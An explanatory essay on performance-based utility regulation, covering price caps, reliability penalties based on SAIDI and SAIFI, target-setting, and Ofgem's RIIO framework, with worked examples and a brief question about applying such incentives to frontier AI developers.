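# Performance-based ratemaking with safety and reliability targets, and whether it could work for AI developers

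## How utility prices are set, and why performance targets were added

Performance-based ratemaking is a way of regulating monopoly utilities, such as electricity and gas networks, that ties part of what a company may charge to results like how often its customers lose power, how quickly it answers their calls, and how many of its workers get hurt. The regulator sets targets in advance, and the company earns more for beating them or less for missing them. The older and still more common method reimburses a company's approved costs and adds a profit. Regulators have mixed the two for over a century. *Performance-Based Regulation in a Restructured Electric Industry* (Biewald, Woolf and colleagues, 1997) describes a "sliding scale" that Massachusetts applied to the Boston Gas Company in 1906, which let the company earn a higher return if it lowered its prices. That experiment lasted ten years.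 Economists usually call such schemes incentive regulation, but "performance-based" is now the usual label in the United States. A few American regulators told the economist Joskow, who surveyed the country's practice in 2024, that "incentive regulation" sounds like a giveaway to the companies.

### The cost-of-service formula

Electricity and gas networks are usually natural monopolies, meaning one set of wires or pipes can serve a town at lower cost than two competing sets. *Improving Utility Performance Incentives in the United States* (LeBel, Shipley and colleagues, 2023) describes the resulting bargain, in which the company gets an exclusive territory and in return must offer safe and reliable service to everyone there, at prices a state commission finds just and reasonable.

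To find those prices under cost-of-service regulation, the commission first works out how much revenue the company needs in a year:

Revenue = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (allowed return × rate base)

The rate base is what the company originally paid for the plant and equipment it uses, less accumulated depreciation. The allowed return is a weighted average of the interest on the company's debt and a profit for its shareholders. IPU-MSU (2017), a handout from the Institute of Public Utilities at Michigan State University, describes this return as "authorized (not guaranteed)" because actual costs and sales may differ from those used in the calculation. The figures all refer to one "test year". This can be a past year, a past year adjusted for known changes, or a forecast, according to NASUCA's *Revenue Requirement 101* (2022), training slides from the association of American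 utility consumer advocates.

A hypothetical utility has a rate base of $1 billion. Lenders supplied half of it at 5% interest, and shareholders supplied the other half, on which the commission allows a 9% return. The overall return is therefore 7%, or $70 million. Adding operating costs of $300 million, depreciation of $50 million and taxes of $30 million, the utility needs $450 million in revenue. If it expects to sell 5 billion kilowatt-hours, the average price is 9 cents per kilowatt-hour.

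Suppose the managers now find a way to run the network for $20 million a year less. If the commission recalculated prices every year, customers would soon receive the whole saving and shareholders almost none of it, so the managers would have little reason to go looking. An extra $20 million of waste would likewise pass into prices unless the commission spotted it and refused to allow it. LeBel and colleagues add a possible bias towards building things, since profit grows with the rate base, though they point out that it arises only where the allowed return is higher than the return investors actually require. (They think it typically has been, in the United States, for three decades.)

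In practice, commissions do not recalculate prices every year. Joskow found that about a third of American electric utilities went through no formal price review between 1958 and 1972, and another third went through one. During such gaps, which economists call regulatory lag, a company keeps what it saves and absorbs what it overspends. Alfred Kahn, the economist who wrote the standard American text on regulation, argued in 1971 that this lag was an advantage of the system. The advantage was mostly accidental, because the company usually decided when to ask for a review, and it asked when its earnings had fallen.

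### Fixing the price for several years

A price cap makes the lag deliberate. The regulator sets a starting price and a rule for changing it, and then leaves both alone for a fixed period, typically three to five years in American electricity plans. Biewald and colleagues give the general form:

Price this year ≤ price last year × (1 + I − X) + Z

I is inflation, X is the productivity gain the regulator expects, and Z covers costs the regulator exempts from the cap, such as a new tax. With inflation at 3%, X at 1% and no exempt costs, the invented company's price may rise from 9 cents to 9.18 cents. A revenue cap applies the same adjustment to total revenue, so $450 million becomes $459 million and the company has no reason to try to increase sales.

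Under either cap, the company keeps the $20 million saving until the next review. The shareholders' profit rises from $45 million to $65 million a year, before the extra tax, and their return rises from 9% to 13%. This gives the company a strong incentive to save money, and the reward is the same whether it does maintenance more efficiently or simply does less of it. If the company trims the trees near its lines half as often, it saves money at once, but the additional power cuts come over several years, and customers cannot switch to another company. Biewald and colleagues also warn that a company may merely postpone maintenance until the next period, when it can ask for a higher budget. In the example, five years of skipped work would be worth $100 million to the shareholders, and customers might then pay a second time for work they had already funded through the first set of prices.

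The British economist Stephen Littlechild noticed the problem when he designed the price cap for British Telecommunications (BT), the state telephone company that the government was preparing to sell. In *Incentive Regulation from the Inside*, Littlechild (2024) recalls that the minister wanted "regulation with a light rein", while officials were proposing maximum and minimum rates of return. Littlechild suggested limiting a basket of charges for services where competition was not imminent, such as line rentals and local calls. These charges could together rise each year by no more than the increase in the retail price index minus X. The government took about 15 months to agree that X should be 3%. Littlechild saw the cap as a stopgap until competitors arrived.

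According to Joskow, Littlechild conceded in *Regulation of British Telecommunications' Profitability* (1983) that a simple cap could create an incentive to reduce service quality. Littlechild judged that identifying every relevant attribute of quality would be too difficult, so he proposed a general clause in BT's licence committing the company to maintain quality.

A general duty covers things nobody thought to measure, but it is vague about how much decline amounts to a breach, and a company that could save a large sum each year has reason to test how far it can let quality fall. That vagueness may have been tolerable for a telephone company that expected competitors. Water companies had no prospect of competition, and when the government privatised them in 1989, it set caps that let prices rise faster than inflation, by 3% to 7% a year at first. The World Bank's *Has Price Cap Regulation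 of U.K. Utilities Been a Success?* explains that the formula was in effect RPI − X + Q, where Q was the cost of investment to meet quality targets, so customers paid for the improvements through their bills. In telecommunications, concern about quality continued even after competitors arrived. In 2021 Ofcom, the British communications regulator, wrote that without regulation Openreach, BT's network business, might lack sufficient incentive to maintain the quality of its wholesale services, a passage that the consultancy Frontier Economics later quoted to Ofcom.

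Quality should in theory fall under a bare cap, but it is harder to establish whether it actually does. Joskow reports that over roughly two decades of caps in British electricity distribution, costs and prices fell while quality of service rose. But the regulator had by then added separate quality incentives to the caps, and he notes that nobody knows how much of the improvement came from privatisation itself. The British record is therefore reassuring about caps with quality incentives, but it provides little evidence about bare caps.

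The second weakness of caps is political. A company works hard to cut costs only if it believes it will keep the savings. When Littlechild, by then the electricity regulator, reset the distribution companies' caps in 1993–95, newspapers accused him of tolerating excess profits and several called for his resignation. He reopened his review and tightened the caps. Biewald and colleagues report that Central Maine Power turned down a price-cap plan in 1986 partly because it expected the state commission to step in quickly if earnings were high and slowly if they were low. Any scheme that pays for results has the same problem, because a large reward looks much like an excess profit once the company has earned it.

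### Joskow's four building blocks

American electricity regulators have adopted performance-based methods piecemeal. Joskow divides their regulation of distribution companies, which own the local wires, into four building blocks that a commission can adopt one at a time.

Performance incentive mechanisms tie money or publicity to particular results. They date from the late 1980s, when some states wanted utilities to help customers use less electricity, which reduced the utilities' sales. John Rowe, then head of the New England Electric System, told Joskow that "the rat needs to smell the cheese". By 2017, 25 states had incentives for energy efficiency, and about 16 had at least some for other matters, including reliability, customer service and employee injuries.

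Under revenue decoupling, the company recovers the lost margin through a later adjustment if customers buy less than the commission assumed, and gives back the surplus if they buy more. About 30 states use decoupling or a narrower version of it for at least one company.

Multi-year rate plans are the American form of the cap. They have a fixed term, and the better ones include yearly adjustments that follow outside indices of cost and productivity. Joskow excludes the "formula rate" plans of some southern states, which also run for years without a full review but adjust prices to match whatever the company spent. He argues that these give worse incentives than ordinary cost-of-service regulation.

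The last block consists of various payments for new initiatives and pilot projects. Massachusetts, for instance, pays its distribution companies a fee of 4% of the cost of the energy they buy under long-term renewable contracts, because the state wants the companies to sign these contracts and they would otherwise bear the risk without compensation.

Only about a dozen states have adopted or are adopting all four, though by one count that Joskow cites, 39 have something that qualifies as performance-based. Joskow finds that even the full package supplements cost-of-service regulation rather than replacing it. The commission still needs the old formula to set the starting revenue and again at the end of each term. In 2022, Massachusetts revised its plan for NSTAR, which serves Boston, in a 550-page order. A little over 100 of those pages concerned the performance plan, and the rest applied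 traditional cost-of-service principles.

LeBel and colleagues explain that the US Constitution's ban on taking property without compensation obliges commissions to approve revenue that covers reasonable operating costs, taxes and a payment for capital. Shareholders are not fully protected from the results of bad management, so commissions can impose penalties, but they do so within a system that requires this minimum revenue. Commissions can also return to cost-of-service regulation if a performance-based plan disappoints them. Maine ran multi-year plans for Central Maine Power from 1995 to 2013, judged the results unsatisfactory, returned to cost-of-service regulation, and did not approve a new plan until 2023.

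### Metrics, targets and money

These schemes use fairly standard terms. Woolf (2023), in *Performance Indices*, a training course for South Carolina's commission, defines a metric as information a utility reports regularly so that others can follow its performance. A target is the level the regulator wants on that metric. An incentive is a reward for reaching the target or a penalty for missing it. A commission can use metrics alone, or metrics and targets without incentives. Many attach no money and instead publish a scorecard, relying on embarrassment or on the company's concern that a poor score may count against it at its next price review.

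Targets that carry financial rewards or penalties can include a dead band, which is a range around the target within which no money changes hands, so that an ordinary bad year does not trigger a payment. They can also include a cap, which here means the most the company can lose or gain. Massachusetts limits total penalties to 2.5% of a company's annual transmission and distribution revenue, which in the NSTAR case came to more than 10% of net income.

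The commission might set the invented company a target of 100 minutes without power per customer per year (a metric called SAIDI), with a dead band from 90 to 110 minutes, a penalty of $400,000 for each minute above 110, and the Massachusetts limit on penalties, which here is $11.25 million. A year with 125 minutes would cost the company $6 million. At about 138 minutes the penalty would reach the limit, and further deterioration would not increase it. If the company got there by saving $20 million on tree trimming, it would still be $8.75 million ahead. Biewald and colleagues recommend that penalties for poor service be at least 1% of shareholders' equity, which is only $5 million in this case. They also recommend that penalties be commensurate with what the utility saves by cutting costs, and in this example only that second rule would protect customers. Most actual schemes have involved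 small sums. LeBel and colleagues describe the evidence on performance incentives as mixed or inconclusive, partly for that reason and partly because it is hard to say how a utility would have performed without the incentives.

That difficulty begins with setting the target. Joskow describes two common approaches, in which the commission compares the company either with its own past performance or with similar companies elsewhere. A single year is a poor baseline because the weather varies, and Biewald and colleagues favour the average of the latest three years. Comparing companies is also hard when one runs a rural network on poles and another runs a city network under the streets.

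A regulator must also decide whether to measure inputs, outputs or outcomes. Inputs are the money and effort a company puts in, outputs are the work or service it delivers, and outcomes are what happens to people as a result. For a gas network, spending on pipe replacement is an input, the length of pipe replaced is an output, and the number of people hurt in explosions is an outcome. People use these terms loosely, and British regulators in particular often say "outputs" for results that Americans would call outcomes.

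Woolf similarly divides metrics into those based on outcomes, on programmes and on specific actions. Outcome metrics leave the company free to find the best method, but chance and outside events can affect the result much more than the company does. Action metrics are easy to count and hard to dispute, and Woolf recommends them where the final result may be beyond the company's control. But the company can complete an action without anyone knowing whether it did any good.

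No regulator sets the prices charged by frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. There is no agreed measure of how safe their systems are, and the worst failures may be rare and catastrophic. Could part of a developer's income still depend on its safety results, and if so, on which ones?

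## Penalties and rewards for power cuts

Regulators who fix a utility's prices for several years usually add a separate incentive for reliability, because the company could otherwise profit from letting it decline. *State Performance-Based Regulation Using Multiyear Rate Plans for U.S. Electric Utilities* (Lowry, Makos and colleagues, 2017) found that incentives in such plans most often covered reliability and customer service. By 2007, twenty American states had reliability penalties and a few of them also had rewards, according to a count cited in Malla's *The Effects of Quality Standards on Electricity Service Reliability*. Italy, Norway and Great Britain adopted similar schemes in the early 2000s, and France did so in 2009, according to *Regulatory impact on Quality of Electricity Distribution Services* (Weiss, Ravillard and colleagues, 2023).

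### Counting interruptions and minutes

These schemes mostly use the same few averages. Suppose a company with N customers has m interruptions in a year, and interruption k leaves Nₖ customers without power for Dₖ minutes. Then:

SAIFI = (N₁ + N₂ + … + Nₘ) ÷ N

SAIDI = (D₁N₁ + D₂N₂ + … + DₘNₘ) ÷ N

CAIDI = SAIDI ÷ SAIFI

SAIFI, the System Average Interruption Frequency Index, is the number of interruptions per customer. SAIDI, the System Average Interruption Duration Index, is the number of minutes without power per customer. CAIDI, the Customer Average Interruption Duration Index, is the average length of an interruption for the customers who lose power.

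A company with 1,000,000 customers might have two faults, one that cuts off 50,000 of them for 120 minutes and another that cuts off 200,000 for 30 minutes. That makes 250,000 customer interruptions, so SAIFI is 0.25. Each fault accounts for 6 million customer-minutes, so SAIDI is 12 minutes and CAIDI is 48 minutes.

CAIDI is a poor basis for a payment because it can rise when reliability improves. If the company had prevented the second fault, SAIFI would have fallen to 0.05 and SAIDI to 6 minutes, but CAIDI would have risen to 120 minutes because only the long interruption would remain. SAIDI is safer, but it doesn't show how the lost minutes are spread among customers. A village of 1,000 customers that lost power for 200 hours would also add 12 minutes to the company's SAIDI. Colombia's rules address this by requiring compensation for the worst-served customers.

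Definitions of an interruption also differ. Malla found that most American utilities count an outage as an interruption only after five minutes, while a few start at one or two. Italy's regulator counts anything over three minutes as a long interruption, according to Cambini, Fumagalli and Rondi in *Incentives to Quality and Investment*. A four-minute outage therefore counts in Italy but not at most American utilities.

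### From past results to a target

The invented company in the previous section had a SAIDI target of 100 minutes. Suppose it serves a million customers and its SAIDI over the last five years was 104, 97, 142, 101 and 96 minutes. The average is 108, but 40 of the third year's minutes came from a storm on a single day. Without that day the average is 100, which the commission adopts as the target.

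Many regulators decide which days to leave out by a method in Standard 1366 of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). An analyst takes the SAIDI of each day over five years, converts these figures to natural logarithms, and calculates the mean (α) and standard deviation (β) of the logarithms. A day counts as a "major event day" if its SAIDI is above

T = e^(α + 2.5β)

The method uses logarithms because most days bring very few outages and a handful bring a great many. An ordinary standard deviation would depend largely on the storms that the analyst is trying to identify. If a typical day at the invented company adds 0.15 minutes and β is 1.2, the threshold is 0.15 × e³, or about 3 minutes. Two or three days a year would exceed it if the logarithms followed a normal distribution. The calculation entirely excludes any day above the threshold.

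This protects the company from paying penalties for bad weather, but it also excuses some of the company's own decisions. Storms bring down more lines where nobody has trimmed the trees, and Malla points out that a utility can prepare for ice storms if they are common in its area. Also, because a day with 2.9 minutes counts in full while one with 3.1 minutes is excluded, the company could improve its official record on a bad evening by restoring power more slowly.

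Chance still affects the results after storms are excluded. The five adjusted figures have a standard deviation of about 3.4 minutes. The dead band in the earlier example, from 90 to 110 minutes, extends about three standard deviations on each side, so the company would very rarely pay a penalty for bad luck. But service could also get 9 minutes worse and stay that way for years without a penalty. With a band from 95 to 105 minutes, the company would pay for that decline, but also for an occasional unlucky year.

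### What a lost minute is worth

Outside the dead band, the invented company paid $400,000 for each extra minute until it reached the cap. A commission can choose such a rate simply because it looks large enough to worry the managers, or it can work out what a power cut costs customers. Economists call the cost of going without a unit of electricity the value of lost load. They often estimate it by asking customers what they would pay to avoid an interruption. Then:

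Rate per minute of SAIDI = electricity delivered in an average minute × value of lost load

The invented company sells 5 billion kilowatt-hours a year, or about 9,500 in an average minute. If customers value each lost kilowatt-hour at $20, the penalty should be about $190,000 per minute. A penalty of $400,000 per minute corresponds to a value of about $42 per kilowatt-hour.

Italy's regulator sets its rates this way. After a customer survey, it chose 18 euro cents per minute for each kilowatt of average demand for households, and 36 cents for other customers. These rates equal €10.80 and €21.60 per kilowatt-hour.

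A company that faces the right rate has a reason to keep improving until preventing another minute of power cuts would cost more than it is worth to customers. Stopping there maximizes the value of the service minus the cost of delivering it, which is how Brown and Sappington (2023) define the best level of quality. The regulator does not need to know what improvements cost, because the company can compare its own costs with the rate.

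The regulator does have to know the value of lost load, and one figure per kilowatt-hour is crude because it values the first minute of a power cut the same as the tenth hour, and a hospital's supply the same as an empty holiday flat's. When Ofgem, the British energy regulator, designed an incentive for the national high-voltage transmission network after a blackout in London in 2003, it argued that accurate figures were very hard to obtain. The incentive applied no reward or penalty within 5% of past performance, and it capped both gains and losses. As Joskow reported in 2014, its rates were consistent with a value of £33 per kilowatt-hour, around ten times the figure implicit in Ofgem's incentives for local distribution networks. Ofgem explained that it wanted the rate to get managers' attention and had not derived it from customers' losses.

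### Resetting the target

If a commission bases the target on the company's own past results, good results make the next target harder to meet. Suppose the commission sets the target every five years at the average of the previous five, pays rewards as well as charging penalties, and uses the $400,000-a-minute rate with no dead band. At the start of a period, the company installs equipment that permanently cuts SAIDI by 10 minutes. It earns $4 million a year for five years, and then the target falls by 10 minutes and the reward stops. The company has received $20 million for equipment that may serve customers for forty years. Unless it can also recover the cost of such long-lived improvements through its ordinary prices, it will turn down many that customers would pay for.

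The five-year average does at least make the total reward the same whenever the company makes the improvement. If it installs the equipment in the last year of a period, it earns $4 million that year. Only one of the five years in the average includes the improvement, so the next target falls by 2 minutes. The company then earns $3.2 million a year on the remaining 8 minutes, which again brings the total to $20 million.

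Unfortunately, the same averaging also lets the company recover its penalties. Suppose it skimps on repairs for one year, and SAIDI rises by 10 minutes before returning to normal. The company pays a $4 million penalty. Its next target is then 2 minutes easier for five years, which is worth $800,000 a year, so it gets the $4 million back without interest. That is reasonable if a bad year was due to bad luck, but a company that chose to skimp also keeps what it saved on repairs. Basing the target on only the latest year would be much worse, since one bad final year would cost the company $4 million and bring in $20 million over the next period.

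A wide dead band allows a slower decline in reliability. With a target of 100 minutes and a margin of 10, SAIDI can settle at 109 without a penalty. The next target is then 109, so SAIDI can rise to 118, and in the third period it can reach 127, which is 27% more time without power than the original target, still without a penalty. A commission could refuse to ever loosen a target, but it would then sometimes punish a company for changes in its territory or weather that are nobody's fault.

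Targets based on other companies' results avoid most of this, because a company's own record has little effect on what the regulator demands of it. Italy's regulator groups more than 300 districts by population density. Starting in 2004, it gave every district in a group 12 years to reach the same SAIDI standard, so the districts that started worse had to improve faster. Rewards and penalties pass through a single national account, and customers everywhere share any surplus or deficit, because Italian law requires the same distribution prices throughout the country.

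### Massachusetts, Britain and Australia

Massachusetts uses penalties, with a dead band and the limit of 2.5% of transmission and distribution revenue described in the previous section. In a 2020 evaluation, the state commission charged Massachusetts Electric $13,678,603 for missing some of its benchmarks. Joskow compares this with net income of about $80 million in the company's rate case. The penalty was clearly large enough for shareholders to notice, though some of it may have been for problems other than power cuts.

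Britain's Interruptions Incentive Scheme, which covers the local distribution networks, has rewards as well as penalties. Ofgem measures customer interruptions per 100 customers, which is SAIFI multiplied by 100, and customer minutes lost, which is SAIDI. It regulates 14 distribution areas that report on common definitions, so it can set targets partly by comparing them. It identifies exceptional weather by the number of faults in a day instead of the minutes lost, so a company can't make a day count as exceptional by restoring power slowly.

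The Australian Energy Regulator's Service Target Performance Incentive Scheme is closest to the worked example. It generally sets targets at the average performance of the previous five years, excludes major event days using the IEEE method, and bases its penalty and reward rates on surveys of how much customers value reliability. City-centre, urban and rural lines have separate targets. The regulator can raise or lower a distributor's revenue, normally by up to 5%.

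The Massachusetts limit was too low to offset the $20 million a year that the invented company could save on tree trimming. The Australian limit would be $22.5 million, which is high enough. But a limit has no effect until the penalties reach it. At $190,000 per minute, SAIDI would have to worsen by about 105 minutes before the penalty matched the saving. If less trimming added only 50 minutes, the company would save more than it paid in penalties under either limit. On the survey's figures, customers would also prefer the cheaper service if they received the $20 million. Under a cap, they would have to wait until the next price review to receive it.

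According to RMI, an American energy research organisation, American regulators tend to reserve penalty-only incentives for core duties such as reliability, and utilities generally avoid the penalties. RMI concludes that penalties may be an underused way to improve performance. But utilities may also avoid penalties because commissions set targets that the companies would have met anyway, so the number of penalties alone doesn't show whether they improve performance.

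### What happened to outages

The British record does not show how a price cap affects reliability without separate quality incentives. Ter-Martirosyan and Kwoka (2010) studied this in the United States, using SAIDI and SAIFI figures for 1993–1999, when some utilities moved from rate-of-return regulation to price ceilings or similar plans. Only some of the new plans included quality standards with rewards or penalties. Weiss and colleagues report that quality deteriorated under plans without adequate quality controls and improved under plans that had them. Ter-Martirosyan and Kwoka also found that maintenance spending affected SAIDI, as one would expect if companies had been saving money on upkeep.

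This is the most direct evidence that a cap without quality standards harms reliability. It is less useful for designing a remedy, because the study recorded only whether a utility had quality standards, not how much money was at stake. Regulators may also adopt standards where service is already poor, which would make a simple comparison of utilities with and without them misleading. Ter-Martirosyan and Kwoka tried to correct for this with an instrumental variable, a factor that influences whether a regulator adopts standards but has no separate effect on outages.

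Malla's study, a student paper from Illinois State University, covers 62 utilities in 19 states from 1998 to 2011. Utilities with quality standards averaged 108 minutes of outages and 0.96 interruptions a year, compared with 144 minutes and 1.43 interruptions for those without. After adjusting for differences such as customer density and the share of lines underground, Malla found that the standards were associated with outages just under 4% shorter but had no significant effect on their number. So most of the 25% gap in minutes came from other differences between the utilities. Even the 4% is uncertain, because Malla's statistical model relies partly on comparing different companies, which may differ in ways nobody measured. The utilities with standards also spent more per customer on operations and maintenance.

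Weiss and colleagues report much larger improvements among 143 distributors in nine Latin American and Caribbean countries between 2003 and 2019. Average SAIDI was 40.8 hours before the countries introduced penalties or compensation for outages, and 24.1 hours afterwards. SAIFI fell from 29.7 to 16.2. But the averages combine very different experiences:

| Country | SAIDI before (hours) | SAIDI after (hours) |
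|---|---|---|
| Colombia | 130 | 32.9 |
| Ecuador | 104.4 | 14.1 |
| Brazil | 17.6 | 16.8 |
| Costa Rica | 9.7 | 10 |
| Panama | 22.8 | 43.6 |

Outages barely changed in Brazil, which accounted for 63 of the 143 companies, and almost doubled in Panama. The overall averages before and after the rules cover different sets of companies, because Peru has figures only for the years after its rules and Chile only for the years before.

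Weiss and colleagues' preferred regression attributes a fall of 18.2 hours in outage time to the regulation. Brazilian customers had lost only 17.6 hours on average beforehand, so the estimate cannot be right for Brazil, the largest country in the sample. The estimate also relies on a doubtful instrument, the number of electricity customers in a country. This instrument is valid only if customer numbers affect a company's outages solely through regulation, but a country that is connecting many new customers is probably also rebuilding its network. The direction of the result agrees with the American studies, but its size deserves little weight. In the same regression, publishing companies' results on the regulator's website is associated with longer outages. Weiss and colleagues call this finding inconclusive, and it does not support the hope that embarrassment alone will improve service.

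Cambini and colleagues studied how rewards and penalties affect a company's spending, using 2004 to 2009 records from 115 zones of Enel Distribuzione, which delivered 86% of Italy's electricity. Past rewards and penalties helped predict later capital spending but not operating spending. The Italian pricing rules may explain the difference. Customers paid the depreciation and financing costs of new equipment directly, whereas operating costs were under a price cap, so installing a new automatic switch reduced the company's profits less than hiring another repair crew.

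Penalties affected investment most in the quarter of zones with the worst service. Rewards affected it only in the best quarter, and neither had a detectable effect in zones with average service. Customers therefore paid for some rewards that led to no further investment. The prospect of earning those rewards may still have produced the good results in the first place, since the study measured only the response to money already paid. It also covered just one company over six years. Still, the findings give a regulator with a small budget some reason to start with penalties for the worst areas.

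Jamasb, Orea and Pollitt (2012), cited by Weiss and colleagues, concluded that Britain's financial incentives to reduce interruptions were too weak to bring service up to the economically efficient level.

### Why power cuts suit these schemes

A large distributor has many power cuts every year, so good and bad luck partly cancel out, and a real decline in reliability becomes visible within a few years. Power cuts are also easy to count if the company keeps honest records, since each has a start, an end and a number of affected customers. An engineer can usually trace a fault to a piece of equipment and decide whether the distributor was responsible. Customers have experienced power cuts, so they can say in a survey, at least roughly, what avoiding one would be worth to them. If the commission gets the target or the rate wrong, customers lose some minutes of supply or some money, and the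 commission can correct the figure at the next review.

These advantages weaken as failures become larger and rarer. MIT Climate's *Designing Incentive Regulation in the Electricity Sector* (2023) treats rare, severe outages as a separate problem from ordinary reliability. Joskow explains that a transmission network has enough spare routes that power can usually flow around a broken component, so customers lose supply only when several parts fail together. Several years without a blackout may therefore be the result of good maintenance or only of luck.

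## How Ofgem's RIIO ties revenue to outputs

Britain's rewards and penalties for power cuts are part of a larger system that Ofgem calls RIIO, short for Revenue = Incentives + Innovation + Outputs. The equation summarises a principle, that a network company's revenue should depend on what it delivers and whether it finds better ways to deliver it, as well as on its costs. RIIO came out of RPI-X@20, a review that Ofgem ran from 2008 to 2010 to decide whether the RPI − X price cap still suited energy networks after twenty years. By then, companies had to rebuild their networks for low-carbon energy, but the price cap mainly rewarded them for spending less and gave them little reason to prepare.

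The first RIIO controls began in 2013 and lasted eight years. RIIO-2 lasted five years for transmission and gas distribution. RIIO-3 runs from 1 April 2026 to 31 March 2031 and covers three electricity transmission companies, National Gas (which runs the national high-pressure pipelines) and the local gas networks. Local electricity networks, where the Interruptions Incentive Scheme applies, follow a separate timetable.

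Ofgem's *RIIO-3 Final Determinations Overview Document* (2025) approves £28.7 billion of spending upfront: £14.8 billion for gas distribution, £10.7 billion for electricity transmission and £3.2 billion for gas transmission. Ofgem expects network charges for a typical household to rise by about £108 a year by 2031, and the investment to reduce other parts of the bill by about £80.

### One budget for running costs and investment

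Ofgem first decides how much each company should need to spend over the five years. It puts running costs and investment into a single allowance for total expenditure, or "totex". A fraction of this, the capitalisation rate, goes into the company's regulated asset value, the British equivalent of the rate base. Customers repay that part over decades, with a return to investors, and pay the rest straight away. Because Ofgem sets the fraction in advance, a company gains little by buying a new switch instead of hiring a repair crew. Italy's Enel had more reason to prefer the switch because its pricing rules treated the two differently.

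The allowance is Ofgem's estimate of what a company of average efficiency needs to deliver its outputs. Companies propose their own budgets and justify large projects with engineering papers, and Ofgem compares costs across companies where it can. It then takes off 1% a year for productivity gains that it believes even the best company can make. After five years, the allowance for a job that now costs £100 million would be about £95 million, before inflation.

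The companies know their own costs better than Ofgem does, and the final funding figure depends heavily on the evidence they choose to supply. Upfront funding rose by 18% between the draft decisions of July 2025 and the final ones that December, which Ofgem attributes to better evidence and updated modelling. Ofgem approved 79% of the investment National Gas had requested.

### Sharing what a company saves

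A company that spends less than its allowance shares the difference with its customers. In gas transmission, the company's share is 39%. If National Gas has an allowance of £100 million and does the work for £90 million, it keeps £3.9 million of the savings and customers get £6.1 million. If the work costs £110 million, the company bears £3.9 million of the overspend and customers pay the rest.

Ofgem sets the rate partly according to how much it trusts its own cost estimates. The rate is 50% for gas distribution, where Ofgem can compare several similar networks. Electricity transmission has stepped rates instead of a single rate, and Ofgem uses 25% to work out whether a company may ask for extra money. A low rate limits what investors lose if a large construction project goes over budget, which makes the company cheaper to finance, but it also weakens the company's reason to avoid the overrun.

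Sharing savings with customers also reduces a company's incentive to cut costs at the expense of service. The invented American company in the earlier sections kept its whole $20 million saving on tree trimming until the next review. With a 39% sharing rate, it would keep $7.8 million. A penalty of $190,000 per minute would exceed that share once SAIDI had worsened by about 41 minutes, instead of about 105.

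This can deter savings that customers would want. If less trimming added only 50 minutes, customers would still prefer the cheaper service, but the company would not make the change, because it would pay a $9.5 million penalty and keep only $7.8 million of the savings. The regulator would have to multiply the penalty by 39% as well to make the company weigh cost against service as its customers would. A regulator that worries more about neglect than waste might reasonably leave the penalty unchanged.

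### Which results affect revenue

Ofgem requires outputs to be "specific, measurable and substantively within the control of network companies to deliver". The basic allowance normally pays for a target level of each output. Where customers gain from better service or lose from worse service, Ofgem can add an output delivery incentive based on how far the company's performance was from the target.

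Some of these incentives are financial, such as a new one in RIIO-3 for gas distributors to repair leaks faster. Others are reputational, meaning that Ofgem or the company publishes the results but there is no financial reward or penalty. Ofgem is more likely to choose a reputational incentive when it is less certain that it can set a sound target, measure performance, or estimate what an improvement is worth to customers.

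Environmental performance is one such case. Each company sets its own targets and reports on them every year, and Ofgem assesses the reports. Ofgem wants all companies to use the same indicators so that outsiders can compare them. Some companies objected that they would waste effort reporting on matters of low priority to them. Ofgem promised to consider this but kept its aim of using common indicators throughout.

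Ofgem's caution about tying money to results is sensible, since a payment based on a bad measure could reward the wrong behaviour. But it leaves the results that are hardest to measure with the weaker incentive of publicity, which did not appear to help on its own in Latin America.

Some standards are too important to leave to a price adjustment, because a company's managers could decide that poor service was worth losing, say, £5 million. Ofgem therefore writes minimum standards into the companies' licences and may take formal enforcement action against a company that does not meet them. These licence obligations can cover processes as well as results. For example, companies must publish a strategy for avoiding staff shortages and keep it up to date.

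### Taking back money for work not done

A sharing rate alone treats skipped work as a saving. If National Gas received £10 million to refurbish equipment and didn't do the work, it would keep £3.9 million. A price control deliverable prevents this by tying the money to specific work, so that customers can get all of it back if the work isn't done.

Ofgem uses "mechanistic" deliverables for routine work with well-understood costs, and companies automatically refund the money for anything they don't deliver. Under RIIO-3, Cadent, the largest gas distributor, has funding for the additional cost of buying 1,355 medium-sized electric vans instead of petrol or diesel ones. If it acquires only 1,000, it loses this funding for the other 355. Cadent's basic budget still covers the cost of an ordinary van, so it can buy one if an electric model proves impractical.

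Even counting vans caused disputes. Wales & West Utilities wanted its own unit costs because networks differ in size, and the transmission company for the north of Scotland said that a uniform approach did not suit remote and harsh terrain. Ofgem replied that the cost of an electric vehicle should not vary by region. It based the common rates on the lowest cost that any company had reported for each type of vehicle. (The Scottish company later dropped out of the scheme because its revised figures contained no vehicles that qualified.)

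"Evaluative" deliverables apply to large projects with a clearly defined scope. Ofgem examines what the company built and decides how much money, if any, should go back to customers. This means Ofgem can accept a better solution than the one in the company's plan, but the company can't be sure in advance how Ofgem will judge its work.

Deliverables are good at preventing a company from keeping money for work it never did, but they don't establish that the work was worth doing. Cadent will meet its target if it acquires the vans, regardless of how much its staff drive them.

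### Changing the budget during the five years

Ofgem tries to fix revenue in advance, but a badly wrong forecast would leave a company with far too much money or far too little, so RIIO includes several ways to adjust the allowance. Ofgem can link the allowance to a price index when only prices are uncertain, or pay a fixed amount per unit when only the quantity of work is uncertain. For small sums, it may grant a "use it or lose it" allowance, which the company can spend without further approval but cannot keep as profit. Costs entirely outside a company's control are passed through to customers.

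If both price and quantity are uncertain, or nobody has yet shown that a project is necessary, Ofgem may use a reopener. This lets it reconsider part of the budget during the control. In most cases the company can apply in one of two one-week windows each year, and the adjustment has to satisfy this test:

Additional cost × sharing rate > 0.5% of average annual base revenue

National Gas has base revenue of £1,288.7 million a year, so the right-hand side is about £6.4 million. Dividing this by 0.39 gives a threshold of £16.5 million. If an unexpected bill is £15 million, the company cannot use an ordinary reopener and has to pay £5.9 million itself. If the bill is £20 million, it can ask Ofgem to add the whole efficient cost to its allowance.

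Several companies wanted a lower threshold or permission to combine smaller projects to reach it. Ofgem refused because it wants companies to manage some risk and does not want to spend time on minor claims. Its position is reasonable, but the cut-off gives companies a reason to forecast £17 million instead of £16 million.

Reopeners matter most in electricity transmission. Investment there could exceed £70 billion over the five years, against upfront allowances of £10.7 billion. Projects already under way bring the committed total to at least £44 billion, but Ofgem will still decide on much of the spending as the work proceeds. For that spending, RIIO is closer to the old practice of reviewing a company's costs than its name suggests, because the incentive to save begins only after Ofgem has approved a project's budget.

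### Paying for an honest plan

A company gains from exaggerating its forecast costs, because it keeps part of any underspend. Ofgem's business plan incentive is meant to counter this by rewarding companies that submit ambitious, well-justified plans and penalising those that don't. Ofgem expresses the reward or penalty in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) of return on the shareholders' part of the regulated asset value.

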